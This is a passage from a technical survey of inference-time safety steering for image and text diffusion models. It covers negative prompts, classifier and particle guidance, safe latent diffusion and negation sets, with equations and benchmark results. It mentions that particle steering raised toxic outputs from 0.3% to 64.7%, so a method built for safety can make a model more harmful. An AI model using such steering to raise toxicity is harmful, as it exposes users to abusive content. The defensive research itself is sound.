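Making the scale dynamic helped a lot on one set, somewhat on another and not at all on a third. On three versions of a fourth set, Ring-A-Bell, fixed and dynamic guidance were nearly tied at around 20%. The gain was larger and steadier for violent content, where success rates were 63% to 76% with fixed guidance and 35% to 40% with dynamic guidance.

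Dynamic guidance suppressed Van Gogh's style better than a fixed prompt did, but it also weakened other painters' styles. In a test with 30 human judges, the judges recognised Van Gogh's style in 30% of images with dynamic guidance, compared with 38% with a fixed prompt. They recognised other painters' styles in 72% of images, compared with 82%. Concept removal guidance did better than dynamic guidance on both measures, at 26% and 82%, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how dynamic guidance estimates when to act.

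Takagi and Sugiyama propose estimating the class probability $p(u \mid x)$ from many samples generated in parallel, and targeting an explicit distribution proportional to $p(x)\,(1 - p(u \mid x))^{\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$, this is the distribution the NOT gate is meant to produce. Higher values of $\lambda$ suppress borderline cases more strongly, but they don't create the runaway preference for rare outputs that fixed negative guidance does, because the weight on $p(x)$ never exceeds 1.

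## Steering with a safety classifier or reward model

A negative prompt depends on what the diffusion model has learned about the unwanted content. A safety classifier is a separate network that takes an image or a text and returns the probability that it is safe. A reward model is similar but can return a score on any scale. Many operators already use such networks to filter finished outputs, and classifier-based guidance uses them during generation. For images, the classifier's gradient gives the direction in which to change the image. Text models instead have to score alternative tokens, approximate a gradient or choose among several drafts.

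### Classifier gradients in images

Image guidance works with the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy latent. It points in the direction that makes the latent more plausible fastest, and the sampler can calculate it from the denoiser's prediction as $(a_t \hat z - z_t)/b_t^2$. Bayes' rule turns the ordinary score into one for safe images by adding a term from the classifier:

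$$\nabla_{z_t} \log p(z_t \mid c, \text{safe}) = \nabla_{z_t} \log p(z_t \mid c) + \gamma\,\nabla_{z_t} \log p(\text{safe} \mid z_t, c)$$

The equation is exact when the guidance scale $\gamma$ is 1, and larger values steer more strongly toward safe images. The denominator in Bayes' rule, the overall probability of a safe image, doesn't depend on $z_t$, so its gradient is zero and the sampler doesn't need to calculate it. In text, the equivalent denominator accounts for most of the computation.

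The classifier in this formula has to score noisy latents. Common safety classifiers such as NudeNet, which detects nudity, work only on clean images, and training one for every noise level is expensive. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe a way around this. The sampler gives the classifier the denoiser's current prediction of the clean image. If $h$ is the classifier's safety score,

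$$p(\text{safe} \mid z_t, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(z_0) \mid z_t, c\big] \approx h\big(\hat z(z_t, c)\big)$$

The approximation scores the average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one, instead of averaging their scores. Early in generation that average is blurry, and its score may be a poor guide to the final image. The gradient is also correct only if $h$ is proportional to the true probability of safety, so a classifier that ranks images correctly but uses the wrong scale can still distort the output.

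Na and colleagues found that distortion was less of a problem when they applied the gradient to the prompt instead of the latent. Their method, safe text embedding guidance, adjusts the embedding $c$, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the image model:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, h\big(\hat z(z_t, c)\big)$$

The sampler predicts the clean image, computes its safety score, moves the embedding a distance set by $\rho$ in the direction that raises that score, and denoises with the new embedding. For small $\rho$, Na and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to adding a safety term to the diffusion model's score function, as in ordinary classifier guidance. In their experiments on nudity, violence and artists' styles, the method removed unwanted content better than retraining and other training-free methods.

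### Why tokens have no gradient

Tokens have no such gradient, because no word lies one thousandth of the way from "hurt" to "help". Text models that denoise in a continuous space avoid this problem, and Schiff and colleagues cite two from 2022. Diffusion-LM represents tokens as continuous embeddings and steers them by Langevin sampling, which takes repeated small steps along the classifier's gradient with some random noise added. SSD-LM adds Gaussian noise to logits, the raw scores behind a model's token probabilities, and takes its gradients from existing classifiers. Both can use the image method almost unchanged until they have to convert the numbers into tokens at the end.

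These models were much weaker at modelling language. On LM1B, a collection of about a billion words, Schiff and colleagues list a perplexity of 118.6 for Diffusion-LM, compared with 27.0 for the masked model MDLM and 22.3 for an ordinary autoregressive transformer. Steering the stronger discrete models requires a method that works on tokens.

### Scoring every candidate token

Schiff and colleagues' discrete classifier-based guidance, or D-CBG, tries out each candidate token and asks how it would affect the classifier's output. Let $p_\ell(v)$ be the sampler's ordinary probability of having token $v$ at position $\ell$ after the step, and $x_t^{\ell \to v}$ the current sequence with only that position changed to $v$. The guided probability is

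$$\tilde p_\ell(v) = \frac{1}{Z_\ell}\; p_\ell(v)\; h\big(x_t^{\ell \to v}\big)^{\gamma}$$

where $h$ is now the classifier's probability that the text is safe and $Z_\ell$ makes the results sum to one.

Suppose the draft is "I will □ you" and the sampler would choose "hurt" with probability 50%, "help" with 30% and "call" with 20%. The classifier gives the sentence a 0.1 probability of being safe if the word is "hurt" and 0.9 if it is "help" or "call". At $\gamma = 1$, multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.18, which rescale to 10%, 54% and 36%. At $\gamma = 2$, which squares the classifier's probabilities, "hurt" falls to 1.2%.

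D-CBG is less likely than negative prompts to promote rare tokens. The factor $h^\gamma$ can't exceed 1, so a nonsense word with an ordinary probability of 0.1% would reach only about 0.2% in this example, even with a perfect safety score. It could become the most likely word only if all the plausible words had very low safety scores.

Guiding whole sequences exactly is impossible because it would require a sum over every possible text. With 128 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 600 digits. Schiff and colleagues therefore assume that the guided positions are independent given the current draft, which lets the formula treat each position separately.

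As with negative prompts, harmful phrases can get past the classifier when the sampler reveals several words in one step. The classifier scores "shoot □" and "□ people", which may both look harmless, but it never scores "shoot people".

### The cost of an exact calculation

Even if positions are treated as independent, the classifier has to score every token in every position. For 128 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is 6.4 million evaluations per denoising step. A classifier that handled 10,000 texts per second would need almost 11 minutes for one step and about 23 hours for a 128-step generation. LLaDA's larger vocabulary raises the count to 16 million evaluations per step.

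Masked diffusion can reduce this work, since fixed tokens don't need scoring. If the sampler reveals one token per step, this halves the total. Scoring only the 20 most likely tokens at each position would reduce it far more, cutting the count to 2,560 per step, but unlikely tokens would then need some other treatment, such as removal.

D-CBG adapts FUDGE, Kevin Yang and Dan Klein's 2021 method for autoregressive models. FUDGE also scores candidate tokens with a classifier, but an autoregressive model generates only the next token, so FUDGE needs 50,000 evaluations where D-CBG needs 6.4 million. Schiff and colleagues tested the exact version of D-CBG on small molecules written as strings of 32 symbols from a vocabulary of 40, which takes only 1,280 evaluations per step.

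### The first-order shortcut

For larger problems, Schiff and colleagues estimate all the scores at once. A neural classifier receives each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, and its formulas also accept fractions, even though no real token corresponds to them. The classifier's gradient with respect to these lists therefore exists as a mathematical quantity. A first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the slope at the current text in a straight line, gives

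$$\log h\big(x_t^{\ell \to v}\big) \approx \log h(x_t) + G_{\ell, v} - G_{\ell, u}$$

where $u$ is the current token at position $\ell$ and $G_{\ell,v}$ is the gradient's entry for token $v$ there. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier produce the whole table $G$, replacing the 6.4 million evaluations. The classifier must use the same vocabulary as the diffusion model, which rules out many existing ones.

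The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. It is likely to be wrong when a word's effect depends strongly on its context, as with "not", or when the classifier's output is nearly flat at the current text but changes sharply elsewhere. In masked diffusion, the slope is calculated on text with a mask in that position, so the approximation has to estimate the effect of the full change from a mask to a word.

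The molecule experiments show how much accuracy the shortcut can lose. The models had to generate molecules with high drug-likeness, a score from 0 to 1, or with many rings. The training molecules have an average drug-likeness of 0.47 and an average of 1.74 rings. Below, "valid" is the share of 1,024 generated strings that describe a possible molecule, and the averages cover valid molecules that were not in the training data.

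| Model and target | $\gamma$ | Exact: valid | Exact: average | Shortcut: valid | Shortcut: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, drug-likeness | 3 | 41% | 0.58 | 24% | 0.47 |
| Uniform-state, drug-likeness | 3 | 92% | 0.58 | 90% | 0.51 |
| Masked, rings | 1 | 14% | 5.00 | 44% | 2.52 |
| Uniform-state, rings | 1 | 78% | 4.12 | 96% | 2.49 |
| Masked, rings | 10 | 0% | none | 11% | 4.75 |
| Uniform-state, rings | 10 | 87% | 4.76 | 80% | 4.70 |

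With the shortcut at $\gamma = 3$, the masked model's drug-likeness stayed at the training average. The shortcut did better on ring count at high scales, and with the uniform-state model it nearly matched the exact method at $\gamma = 10$. A higher scale can therefore make up for some of the shortcut's error, at least for a property as simple as ring count. A sentence's harmfulness depends more on how its words combine, so drug-likeness may be the better comparison.

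The exact method failed completely on the masked model at high guidance scales. Schiff and colleagues observed that the model filled in almost the whole sequence in the first steps and could not correct its mistakes. The cause is probably the same speed-up as in D-CFG, since the options at a masked position include leaving it masked. In the first of 32 steps, a mask has about a 3% chance of becoming a token. If the likely tokens all made the target ten times as probable as the mask did, guidance at $\gamma = 3$ would raise that chance to 97%. A safety classifier could cause the opposite problem by scoring masks as safer than tokens, which would delay most of the text until the last steps and force the sampler to reveal many tokens at once.

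NOS, a 2023 method from Nate Gruver and colleagues, instead applies the classifier's gradient to the hidden states, the continuous numbers inside the diffusion model. It had no useful effect in the same experiments, leaving drug-likeness at 0.45 for the masked model and 0.47 for the uniform-state model.

### Scoring an unfinished text

D-CBG also needs a classifier that can score corrupted text. With LLaDA's noise schedule, a 128-token answer has only about 13 visible tokens a tenth of the way through generation. An ordinary toxicity classifier isn't trained on such text, so its output may be meaningless. Schiff and colleagues trained their classifier on corrupted molecules, using masks for the masked model and random symbols for the uniform-state model. A safety team would have to do the same with labelled text and repeat the work for each type of corruption.

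Even a perfect classifier would often be unsure early in sampling, because it has to estimate how likely the current draft is to end up unsafe across all the ways of completing it. "How to kill □ □" might become a question about weeds, a frozen computer program or a person. A moderate score is correct at that point, but it gives the sampler little direction. As with the NOT gate, a clear signal may come too late.

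Image guidance gets around this by scoring the predicted clean image. For text, that prediction is a set of probability vectors, which an ordinary classifier can't take as input. The sampler can instead draw a token from each vector and score the complete draft. Any existing classifier can score such a draft, but tokens drawn independently may combine badly, as in "New Angeles". Drawing tokens also blocks gradients, so methods that score these drafts have to select among them.

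### Best-of-N and particle steering

The simplest of these methods is best-of-N selection. The model writes $N$ complete answers independently, a classifier scores them, and the operator keeps the highest-scoring one. The classifier only has to score finished text, and the operator doesn't need access to the model's probability vectors, so best-of-N also works on closed models such as Mercury.

Particle methods select among candidates during generation. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Feynman-Kac steering. It aims to sample from the model's ordinary distribution multiplied by $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$, where $r(x_0)$ is the reward of the finished text $x_0$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. The sampler runs several generations, called particles, in parallel. At intervals,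 it draws a complete draft from each particle's current prediction, scores the drafts and resamples the particles, copying promising ones and dropping poor ones. The copies then diverge because each continues with new random draws.

One way to weight the particles is by how much their scores have improved since the last check. Suppose four particles each had a safety probability of 0.5 at the last check and now have 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If the reward is the logarithm of this probability and $\lambda = 1$, each particle's weight is its new probability divided by its old one, which gives 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Each weight is also the average number of copies that the particle will leave. Over a whole run, the ratios multiply and the intermediate scores cancel, so the final score determines a particle's total weight.

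Because the method never differentiates the reward, it works on tokens as well as latents. Singhal and colleagues tested it by steering a text diffusion model towards toxicity, a demanding test because the model so rarely produces toxic text. With eight particles, they raised the rate of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%, more than gradient guidance or best-of-N achieved. Best-of-8 could have reached 2.4% at most, since it can only select a toxic text if one of the eight is toxic. Particle steering can reach a much higher rate because it builds on partly successful drafts. Anyone who controls the sampler can therefore also use the method to make a model more harmful.

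A single draft per particle gives a noisy estimate of the final reward. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a later particle method that draws several drafts per particle, four in its main toxicity experiment, and combines their scores. All the drafts come from the same probability vectors, so the extra drafts require more runs of the classifier but not of the diffusion model. The experiments also measure toxicity with a second classifier not used for steering. This matters because selection can favour texts that score well because of the first classifier's errors.

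### Safety, fluency and cost on LLaDA and Dream

In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf and colleagues also compared best-of-N with Feynman-Kac steering for safety. LLaDA Base continued 600 unsafe prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (openings from web text) and 600 from BeaverTails (questions and answers with safety labels). Each continuation had 32 tokens and took 32 steps. A small RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and Llama Guard 3 evaluated the results. Feynman-Kac steering resampled every four steps and drew one draft per particle. The table gives perplexity for continuations of the unsafe prompts, measured with GPT-2 Large.

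| Method | Model evaluations | RealToxicityPrompts: unsafe | Perplexity | BeaverTails: unsafe | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32 | 38.6% | 21.1 | 38.6% | 20.6 |
| Best-of-2 | 64 | 30.6% | 20.9 | 32.1% | 22.3 |
| Best-of-4 | 128 | 24.7% | 20.5 | 24.1% | 23.8 |
| Best-of-8 | 256 | 19.0% | 20.5 | 18.6% | 24.2 |
| 2 particles | 64 | 32.4% | 21.5 | 36.2% | 21.2 |
| 4 particles | 128 | 26.2% | 20.8 | 34.6% | 21.9 |
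| 8 particles | 256 | 20.6% | 21.3 | 28.2% | 22.7 |

Best-of-8 roughly halved the unsafe rate on both sets and barely affected fluency. On harmless prompts, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 19.5 with best-of-8 and to 18.2 with eight particles, while similarity to the human continuations stayed the same. Fluency changes little because both methods select among the model's ordinary predictions without altering them.

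Steering with eight particles takes eight times as many runs of the diffusion model, not counting runs of the classifier. Checking the particles every four steps requires around 60 classifier scores, compared with eight for best-of-8. SADDER, which guides the sampler with unsafe examples, reached an unsafe rate of 29.4% on RealToxicityPrompts with the original 32 model runs, but perplexity doubled to 42.1. Using SADDER to generate both candidates for best-of-2 cut the unsafe rate from 30.6% to 26.7% with the same 64 model runs, and raised perplexity from 20.9 to 28.8.

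Best-of-8 still produced unsafe text 19.0% of the time. The rate would be only 0.05% if each draft had an independent 38.6% chance of being unsafe and the classifier always picked a safe draft when there was one. Some prompts probably lead to unsafe text almost every time, so extra drafts don't help, and the toxicity classifier sometimes gives the best score to a text that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe.

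Particle steering never beat best-of-N at the same budget in this comparison, the opposite of what Singhal and colleagues found. The difference may be due to the targets. They steered toward toxic text, which was so rare that complete drafts almost never contained it. Here the target is safe text, and most of LLaDA's continuations are already safe, so a few attempts usually produce one. In that case, resampling on noisy early scores can do harm, because it may discard a particle that would have ended well and copy one with a harmful word already fixed in place.

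Dream's Base version gave similar results. Its unsafe rate on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 46.8% to 24.6% with best-of-8 and to 25.1% with eight particles. On BeaverTails, it fell from 38.7% to 20.0% with best-of-8 and to 27.8% with eight particles. Yusuf and colleagues did not test D-CBG, and the molecule experiments give no direct evidence of how it would compare on harmful text.

### Uneven results on uniform-state models

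Yusuf and colleagues also tried best-of-N on two small uniform-state models, using 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 128 denoising steps. On Duo, best-of-8 reduced the unsafe rate to 33.1%, the lowest of any method they tested on either model. On UDLM, where 68.5% of unmodified outputs were unsafe, selecting from three, five or eight drafts did not help.

Best-of-N can fail this way only if the drafts for each prompt are nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe, or if the classifier's ranking is almost unrelated to the judge's decisions. The second explanation seems more likely for a model of UDLM's size, whose text is often broken and unlike anything in a toxicity classifier's training data. An operator can easily check this by having the judge label several drafts per prompt and measuring how often the classifier ranks a safe draft above an unsafe one.

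## Moving safe latent diffusion to token probabilities

Safe latent diffusion (SLD) tries to push only where the image is heading towards unsafe content, whereas a fixed negative prompt pushes as hard on a picture of a teapot as on a violent scene. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) built it from a negative prompt, a test applied to every number in the latent, a warm-up period and a momentum term. They released it in 2022, and researchers still use it as a standard baseline.

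### How SLD works

The operator describes unsafe content in a prompt $u$. The default is a list of twenty terms, including hate, nudity, blood, theft and cruelty. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise in the latent three times: with the user's prompt $c$, with $u$ and with no prompt. Writing $\hat\varepsilon$ for these predictions, the guided one is

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{guided}} = \hat\varepsilon(\varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[\hat\varepsilon(c) - \hat\varepsilon(\varnothing) - g_t\big]$$

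$$g_t = \mu_t\,\big[\hat\varepsilon(u) - \hat\varepsilon(\varnothing)\big] + s_m\,\nu_t$$

The first line is ordinary classifier-free guidance with a safety term $g_t$ subtracted. The weight $\mu_t$ has a separate value for each number in the latent:

$$\mu_t = \begin{cases}\min\big(1,\; s\,|\hat\varepsilon(c)-\hat\varepsilon(u)|\big) & \text{if } \hat\varepsilon(c)-\hat\varepsilon(u) < \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

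Here $\theta$ is the threshold and $s$ is the safety scale. The formula in the 2022 paper has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the paper's text describes a weight clipped at 1, and *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) uses a minimum.

With $s = 200$ and $\theta = 0$, a difference of −0.02 gives a weight of 1, a difference of −0.002 gives 0.4, and a difference of +0.02 gives 0.

Two additions control the timing. During the warm-up, the sampler leaves out $g_t$ so that the image can take shape, and guidance then changes mostly details. The momentum $\nu_t$ is a running average of past safety terms:

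$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta\,\nu_t + (1-\beta)\,g_t$$

Momentum builds up even during the warm-up, so a part of the image that has been moving toward unsafe content for several steps gets a stronger correction once guidance starts. If the correction before momentum is added stays the same from step to step, a momentum scale $s_m$ of 0.5 eventually doubles the total correction.

Schramowski and colleagues published four settings, meant for runs of about 50 steps. The last column gives their 2022 results on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion.

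| Setting | Warm-up steps | $s$ | $\theta$ | $s_m$ | $\beta$ | Inappropriate images (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | none | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% |

### The 2022 results

The I2P prompts cover seven categories, including hate and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. The rate was 39% without safety guidance and 9% under the max setting. The classifiers also flagged harmless images at about the same rate as that 9%, so the true rate under the max setting may be much lower.

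A text filter would have missed most of these prompts, since only 1.5% of them were classed as toxic. Some of the harm came from the model's associations. The prompt "japanese body" produced nude images more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. SLD's strong setting cut these rates to 12% and about 9%, respectively.

An ordinary negative prompt with the same list of terms reached 18% on I2P, slightly better than the medium setting. Only the strong and max settings clearly beat it. The max setting is itself close to a negative prompt, because its threshold lets almost every number through and its scale brings almost every weight to 1. The unconditional predictions inside the first formula's bracket then cancel, leaving $\hat\varepsilon(c) - \hat\varepsilon(u)$ plus the momentum. Much of the gap between 18% and 9% therefore probably comes from momentum,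 which is the hardest part of SLD to move to text.

### Weaknesses and successors

Yu and Moon trace SLD's failures to the weight $\mu_t$. Clipping it at 1 limits how strongly guidance can counter very unsafe prompts. The weight also grows with the distance between the two predictions, so guidance is strongest where the image least resembles the unsafe concept. Raising the settings spreads guidance over the whole image, which can produce a different image that is just as unsafe. The right setting also varies from prompt to prompt.

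The test also depends on sign, even though neither raising nor lowering a number in the latent is inherently safer. A model could store these numbers with the opposite sign without changing any picture. With a threshold of zero, SLD would then push on exactly the numbers it had previously left alone.

SP-Guard, Yu and Moon's replacement, measures how closely the direction of the user's prompt matches the direction of each unsafe concept, on average, over the first ten steps. The closest match sets the strength of guidance for that prompt. A mask then limits guidance to the 10% of the latent where the unsafe concept has the largest effect.

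Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024) observe in *SafeCFG* that ordinary guidance makes images from harmful prompts more harmful. On their nudity prompts, raising the guidance scale from 0 to 7.5 increased the share of nude images from 11% to 61%. SafeCFG replaces the unconditional prediction with one from a small trained module. For harmless prompts, the module learns to reproduce the unconditional prediction, so guidance works as usual. For harmful prompts, it learns to output $2\hat\varepsilon(c) - \hat\varepsilon(\varnothing)$, which reverses guidance and pushes the image away from the prompt.

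The table compares both methods with SLD on I2P prompts. The FID rows compare images generated for harmless prompts with real images. The two teams used different classifiers, so their figures can't be compared with each other.

| Measure | No guidance | SLD strong | SLD max | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories (Yu and Moon) | 25.2% | 11.6% | 10.0% | SP-Guard: 11.2% |
| FID (Yu and Moon) | 19.4 | 25.8 | 33.9 | SP-Guard: 20.8 |
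| Nudity (Pan and colleagues) | 61% | 9% | 6% | SafeCFG: 4% |
| Violence (Pan and colleagues) | 46% | 17% | 14% | SafeCFG: 14% |
| Illegal activity (Pan and colleagues) | 36% | 10% | 6% | SafeCFG: 10% |
| FID (Pan and colleagues) | 14.2 | 19.1 | 21.0 | SafeCFG: 14.6 |

Both methods are about as safe as full-strength SLD but do far less damage to harmless images. SafeCFG's figures may overstate its safety, because Pan and colleagues also used I2P prompts to train the module.

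Concept removal guidance replaces SLD's thousands of separate tests with a single score for the whole image. Choi and colleagues measured its safety on adversarial prompts, not on ordinary ones like those in I2P. On harmless prompts, the FID between guided and unguided images was 36 with their method and between 57 and 63 with SLD's medium, strong and max settings. Much of this difference comes from the threshold. When they lowered it from 45 to 0, so that guidance acted more often, the FID rose from 31 to 52.

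The newest of these methods, *Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026), keeps SLD and adds a controller. The paper argues that SLD should not rely on a single unsafe prompt to define what to avoid, detect it, build the correction and decide how long to apply it. The controller makes these decisions separately at each step. It can apply a correction in full, apply it after removing the part that conflicts with the user's prompt, or add nothing to SLD's own correction.

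CoPro is a set of ordinary unsafe prompts in seven categories. Without guidance, 22.3% of the images generated from it were inappropriate, compared with 17.0% with SLD and 13.1% with SLD and the controller. SLD alone removed only about a quarter of the inappropriate images, roughly what its weak setting achieved on I2P. Adding the controller to SAFREE, a method that filters the prompt's internal representation, lowered the rate from 15.3% to 8.8%. Human judges found a smaller drop from adding the controller to SAFREE, from 13.0% to 10.7%, but a larger drop from adding it to SLD, from 18.3% to 11.9%.

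### A gate for each token

No published text version of SLD appears to exist as of December 2026, so the token version below is inferred from the formulas and is untested.

SLD's test has a natural counterpart in the probability vectors. Let $p(v)$ be a token's probability under the user's prompt and $n(v)$ its probability under the unsafe one. A gate $m(v)$ can switch negative guidance on for some tokens and off for others:

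$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{n(v)}\right)^{\kappa\, m(v)}$$

$$m(v) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \log p(v) - \log n(v) < \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the strength. With $\theta = 0$, the gate opens only for tokens that are more likely under the unsafe prompt than under the user's prompt. The sign of this difference is meaningful here, unlike in the latent, because a higher probability always means that the model is more likely to choose the token.

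The gate also prevents the surge of rare tokens that fixed negative guidance can cause. In the earlier four-token example, the gate opens only for token A. At $\kappa = 2$, A falls from 50% to 28%, and the nonsense token D rises from 0.1% to 0.14%, whereas ungated guidance raised it to 73%. At $\kappa = 5$, A falls to 9%. D can't exceed 0.2% at any guidance scale, because the tokens outside the gate share the freed probability in their original proportions. The operator can therefore use much higher scales than would be safe without a gate.

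This version measures the unsafe direction from the prediction for the user's prompt, whereas SLD measures it from the unconditional prediction. Copying SLD exactly could raise the probability of a token that the gate had selected for suppression, if the unsafe prompt made that token less likely than no prompt did.

Lowering the probability of a leading token also affects the order in which LLaDA reveals positions. In the example, the highest probability at the position drops from 50% to 43%. A sampler that ranks positions by guided confidence would tend to fill this one later, when more of the sentence is visible, which may help the model choose a better word. However, like D-CBG, the gate can miss harmful phrases made of harmless words.

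### Scale and threshold

SLD's published safety scale of 200 to 5,000 doesn't carry over to token probabilities because it suits differences of a few thousandths between noise predictions. For token A, the difference in log-probability is −0.47, so even a scale of 200 would push the weight far past 1. Clipping would then set every weight to either 0 or 1, which is why the token formula has no separate safety scale. Clipping is also no longer needed for its original purpose, which was to keep images from having values outside the range seen in training, because dividing by $Z$ always gives valid probabilities.

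The threshold should be zero or negative, because a positive one can make the formula raise a token instead of lowering it. At the max setting's $\theta = 1$, the gate would open for any token less than 2.7 times as likely under the user's prompt as under the unsafe one. That includes token C, whose ratio is 1.99, and the formula would then raise it. At −0.7, the gate acts only on tokens at least twice as likely under the unsafe prompt. This ignores small differences that may be errors in the model's estimates, but it also misses token A, which is only 1.6 times as likely.

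### When the request itself is harmful

The gate may stay closed when guidance is most needed. Suppose a user asks for instructions to make a particular drug, and the model gives the drug's key ingredient a probability of 90%. With a general list of twenty unsafe topics as the prompt, the same word might get only 10%. The ratio $p/n$ is then 9, and the gate stays closed because the request makes the harmful word more likely than the list does. Without the gate, negative guidance would make the word even more likely.

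One remedy is to compare the unsafe prompt with a neutral baseline $b$ instead of the user's prompt. If the word has a probability of 0.1% under the baseline, the unsafe prompt makes it a hundred times more likely, and the gate opens. The push should then also use the ratio $b/n$. This requires three denoiser runs per step, compared with one for unguided generation. It also makes the gate more likely to open on harmless text, such as a pharmacist's answer that must name the same ingredient.

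A score for the whole draft, like the one in concept removal guidance, could limit such mistakes. Choi and colleagues' score estimates how much more likely the predicted image is under the unsafe prompt than under no prompt. For images, this takes several approximations. For text, the same quantity is a plain sum over positions $\ell$ and tokens $v$, if the positions are treated as independent:

$$S = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{v} p_\ell(v)\,\log\frac{n_\ell(v)}{b_\ell(v)}$$

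Suppose one position has two options, "hurt" and "help". The unsafe prompt gives them 80% and 20%, and the neutral prompt gives them 20% and 80%. The score is +1.1 if the user's prompt gives "hurt" 90%, zero if it gives 50%, and −1.1 if it gives 10%. The sampler could leave the text unchanged until the total passes a threshold. The drug request would score high even though $p$ exceeds $n$, since the score doesn't compare those two directly. But a long answer with one dangerous line could score low, because hundreds of ordinary words would outweigh it.

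### Related methods for text

The closest published method is SADDER, from Yusuf and colleagues, which also has an on/off gate but applies it to positions instead of tokens. The gate opens when the model's hidden state at a position is closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for safe ones. A graded gate did no better than the on/off one. Because the hidden state reflects the rest of the sentence, SADDER's gate could in principle distinguish "shoot people" from "shoot pictures" once the second word is visible. SADDER needs example answers to calculate the averages, while an SLD-style gate needs only a prompt.

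Two other papers support the idea that a masked model can locate harm in individual tokens. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) trains LLaDA to reconstruct texts given a safety label, which lets the model find the risky tokens in a prompt. A pipeline that uses these tokens to rewrite unsafe prompts made 60.7% of them safe on average. This method works on existing text, whereas *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores the harmfulness of tokens during denoising.

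### Momentum

Momentum makes much less sense for text than for images. In image diffusion, guidance accumulated over several steps can keep moving a latent value in the same direction. A position in masked diffusion changes from a mask to a fixed token in a single step, so the token may already be fixed by the time momentum has built up.

A sampler could keep a running average of the adjustments for every token at each masked position. For a 128-token answer from LLaDA, it would have to store about 16 million numbers, and they would quickly go out of date. Suppose "shoot people" is likely at first, so the stored adjustments lower the probability of "shoot". If the sampler then reveals "pictures" in the next position, "shoot" becomes harmless, but with $\beta = 0.7$, about a sixth of the old adjustment would still be there five steps later.

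In a uniform-state model, accumulated safety guidance could eventually remove a harmful token, but that guidance would become outdated as the surrounding words changed.

Other mechanisms can reproduce two of momentum's effects. A higher $\kappa$ can strengthen the guidance, and the gate makes high values less risky. A single running score for the whole draft can keep evidence from earlier steps without tying it to a particular word, as the NOT gate's estimate of the unwanted class already does.

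### The warm-up

The warm-up is the part most likely to cause problems. Starting guidance late does little harm in an image, but in masked diffusion the tokens revealed during the warm-up are already fixed when guidance begins.

SLD's weak setting starts guidance after 15 of 50 steps, or 30% of the process. If LLaDA wrote a 128-token answer at one token per step, 38 tokens would be fixed before guidance began at the same point. With blocks of 32 tokens, that is the whole first block and six tokens of the second. The first block may determine whether the answer refuses or complies, and everything after it has to be consistent with that.

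Text also has less need for a warm-up, because the denoiser returns a full probability vector for every position at the first step, based on the prompt alone, which gives the gate something to compare. Yusuf and colleagues' Safety-Aware Denoiser uses the opposite schedule, applying guidance from the first step and switching it off later. SLD's successors for images also reduce guidance towards the end. SP-Guard drops its scale from 4 to 1, and *Decoupled Safety Control* starts withdrawing its correction after 72% of the steps.

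A short warm-up is less dangerous in a uniform-state model because guidance can still replace earlier tokens. DiffusionGemma would need a separate warm-up for each canvas, and each warm-up would have to be short enough to leave time for corrections before the canvas is complete.

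## Steering away from a set of unsafe examples

Some unwanted content is easier to collect than to describe. A short negative prompt can't capture a copyrighted novel or a patient's medical record, but an operator can give the sampler a copy to steer away from. A collection of such examples is called a negation set. It can also contain toxic sentences or violent images as examples of a whole category of content. Researchers developed this approach for images, and it changes less than any other image safety method when adapted to text.

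### The safe denoiser for images

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, divide the training images into safe and unsafe ones. The denoiser's prediction $\hat z$, being an average of possible clean images, mixes an average of safe candidates with an average of unsafe ones. Solving for the safe part gives the safe denoiser:

$$\hat z_{\text{safe}} = \hat z + w_t\,\big(\hat z - \hat z_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

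Here $\hat z_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average of the unsafe candidates, and the weight $w_t$ is the odds that the noisy image came from an unsafe original rather than a safe one. The algebra is the same as for the NOT gate, but the unsafe prediction comes from examples instead of a prompt.

The size of the weight affects both how many samples are unsafe and how much of the safe area they cover. In a two-dimensional toy problem, half the exact weight left some samples in the unsafe region. The exact weight kept samples out of that region while still covering the whole safe area. Doubling it also emptied the safe area next to the unsafe region.

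The model supplies $\hat z$. Kim and colleagues estimate $\hat z_{\text{unsafe}}$ as a weighted average of the $N$ images in the negation set:

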